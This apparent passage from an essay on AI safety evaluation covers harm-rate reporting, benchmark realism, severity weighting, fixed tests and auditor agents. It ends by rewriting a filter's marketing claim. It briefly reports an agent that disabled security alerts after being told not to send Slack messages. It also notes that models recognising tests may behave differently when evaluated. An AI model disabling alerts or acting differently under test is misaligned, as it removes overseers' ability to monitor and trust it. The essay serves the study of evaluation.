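Developers often don't publish what a reader would need for such a calculation. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. For Claude 2, for instance, Anthropic reported four failures among 328 prompts, but it had sampled five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Users receive single answers, so the rate per answer is the one that matters to them. The problem extends beyond safety tests. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models.

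### Representative inputs and levels of evidence

Kaur tested whether benchmarks resemble real use by comparing the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with that of 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chats. The similarity score, which is higher for more similar wording, was about 0.18 among the benchmark prompts and 0.06 between them and the real queries. However, most of the real queries were ordinary, while the benchmark prompts imitate attacks. Kaur acknowledges that the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

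Everyday WildChat prompts and Petri's deliberate provocations have little in common, yet they produced almost identical rankings of 11 models. Unrepresentative prompts may therefore be enough for a developer who claims only that one model is safer than another, but claiming a failure rate requires representative prompts.

The condition about rewording addresses a different weakness, that a model may have learned to refuse particular phrases. Kaur recommends that developers also report how consistently a model responds to variants of the same request, and how much worse it does on new kinds of attack. Qwen3Guard, for example, scored high on public prompts but not on new ones.

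A test could meet all three of Kaur's conditions and still not support a claim about what happens to people. A developer should also state which level its evidence comes from: a model's answers to fixed inputs, its conversations with users, or outcomes after people have acted on its advice. In the Oxford trial of health chatbots, success at naming a relevant condition fell sharply from each level to the next, so a result from one level can't support a claim about another. To claim that a chatbot helps patients, a developer needs evidence of outcomes and a control group.

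Applied strictly, this rule goes too far, because it would prevent a developer from making any claim about deployment before deploying. A developer can still make a forecast and label it as one, but the label doesn't make the forecast accurate. In the same trial, simulated patients had whole conversations with the models, and their results still predicted those of real people poorly.

### Severity and probability

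A failure rate treats every failure as equally bad. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on a pass/fail rate. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Also, 81 percent of the benchmarks tested only for risks their makers had defined in advance. Yu and colleagues recommend estimating both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, as safety engineers do. They also advise developers to call a benchmark result an "observed frequency" instead of a probability, since it describes only the prompts in the test.

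Suppose that in a million answers, system A gives 400 insulting ones and one set of usable instructions for a weapon, while system B gives 100 insulting answers and three sets of instructions. B fails far less often. If one set of instructions counts as much as 100 insults, B also does less total harm, with 400 units against A's 500. If it counts as much as 1,000 insults, A is much safer, with 1,400 units against B's 3,100. The totals are equal at a weight of 150, and developers cannot determine by measurement whether the right weight is above or below that. They should publish the separate counts as well as the weighted total, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

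The EU code also requires providers to estimate "the probability and severity of harm", but it accepts a qualitative score such as "moderate", which nobody can later check for accuracy. Accepting such a score is understandable for harms that have never happened, because a precise percentage would be largely invented.

### Cheap tests and rare disasters

Fixed tests are still necessary. A developer can run the same test on every version of a model for little money, and because the items stay the same, a change in the score must come from the model, the testing conditions or chance. Production traffic, by contrast, changes every week. In its statement of 3 December 2026, OpenAI describes using fixed tests to follow known problems across generations of models and notice when one returns. But fixed tests lose value over time, since a test that looked real to one generation may look artificial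 to the next.

OpenAI combines these tests with observations from training and real work, and with auditor agents that search for failures. The observations can reveal problems that nobody had written a test for. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. But OpenAI's internal use reflects how its own researchers work, so it is a limited guide to other workplaces. OpenAI relies mainly on the auditors to find rare failures, and when they find one that the fixed tests miss, it adds a fixed test for it.

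OpenAI argues that the three approaches together provide stronger evidence than any one alone. This is true to the extent that they fail for different reasons, but some of the reasons are shared. For example, a model that recognises tests may behave differently in a fixed test, a simulated conversation or an audit than it does in real use. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it weighs the three approaches when their results disagree.

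Kaur's calculation supports using auditors for rare disasters if the developer measures their success on a model known to have the dangerous ability and on one known to be safe. Both rates affect how much a failed attempt lowers the odds that a model is unsafe. Suppose a team of expert auditors can get dangerous help from 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of safe ones. If one full attempt fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9), or nine. If the team instead succeeds with 85 percent of safe models, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5.

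### One claim rewritten

Consider a company that advertises, "The filter cuts harmful answers by 90%." The sentence doesn't identify the model or the users, and it doesn't make clear whether the figure comes from a test or from real use. With invented details, an accurate version might read:

> In November 2026 we sent Model A, version 3, 1,000 requests for help with violence or self-harm, each as a single message in English. Two trained raters judged 200 of its answers harmful. Filter B, version 2, blocked 180 of these at our standard threshold (90%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 93%). Four of the 20 it missed gave detailed instructions. It also blocked 12 of 1,000 harmless answers. We expect the filter to reduce harmful answers in our chat service for English-speaking adults, but we have not measured by how much. We have not tested it with teenagers, in other languages, in long conversations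 or with agents that use tools. We will repeat the test every six months, and sooner if we change the model, filter or threshold, if we add a language, tool or user group, or if users report a kind of harm the test left out.

The 90 percent figure now describes only the test. For the chat service, the company predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

The company could estimate the size without switching the filter off for anyone. Suppose the model writes a million answers in the chat service, and the filter blocks 300 that reviewers agree are harmful. The reviewers also check a random 50,000 of the answers the filter let through and find ten harmful ones, which implies about 200 among all the answers it let through. The filter would then have blocked 300 of 500 harmful answers, or 60 percent. The interval is wide, from about 45 to 76 percent, because the estimate depends on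 only ten cases. Checking the 50,000 answers at a minute each would take more than 800 hours.

Few companies would print the long version in an advertisement, but they could say briefly that the filter blocked 180 of 200 harmful answers to single questions in English, and that they have not yet measured its effect in real conversations.
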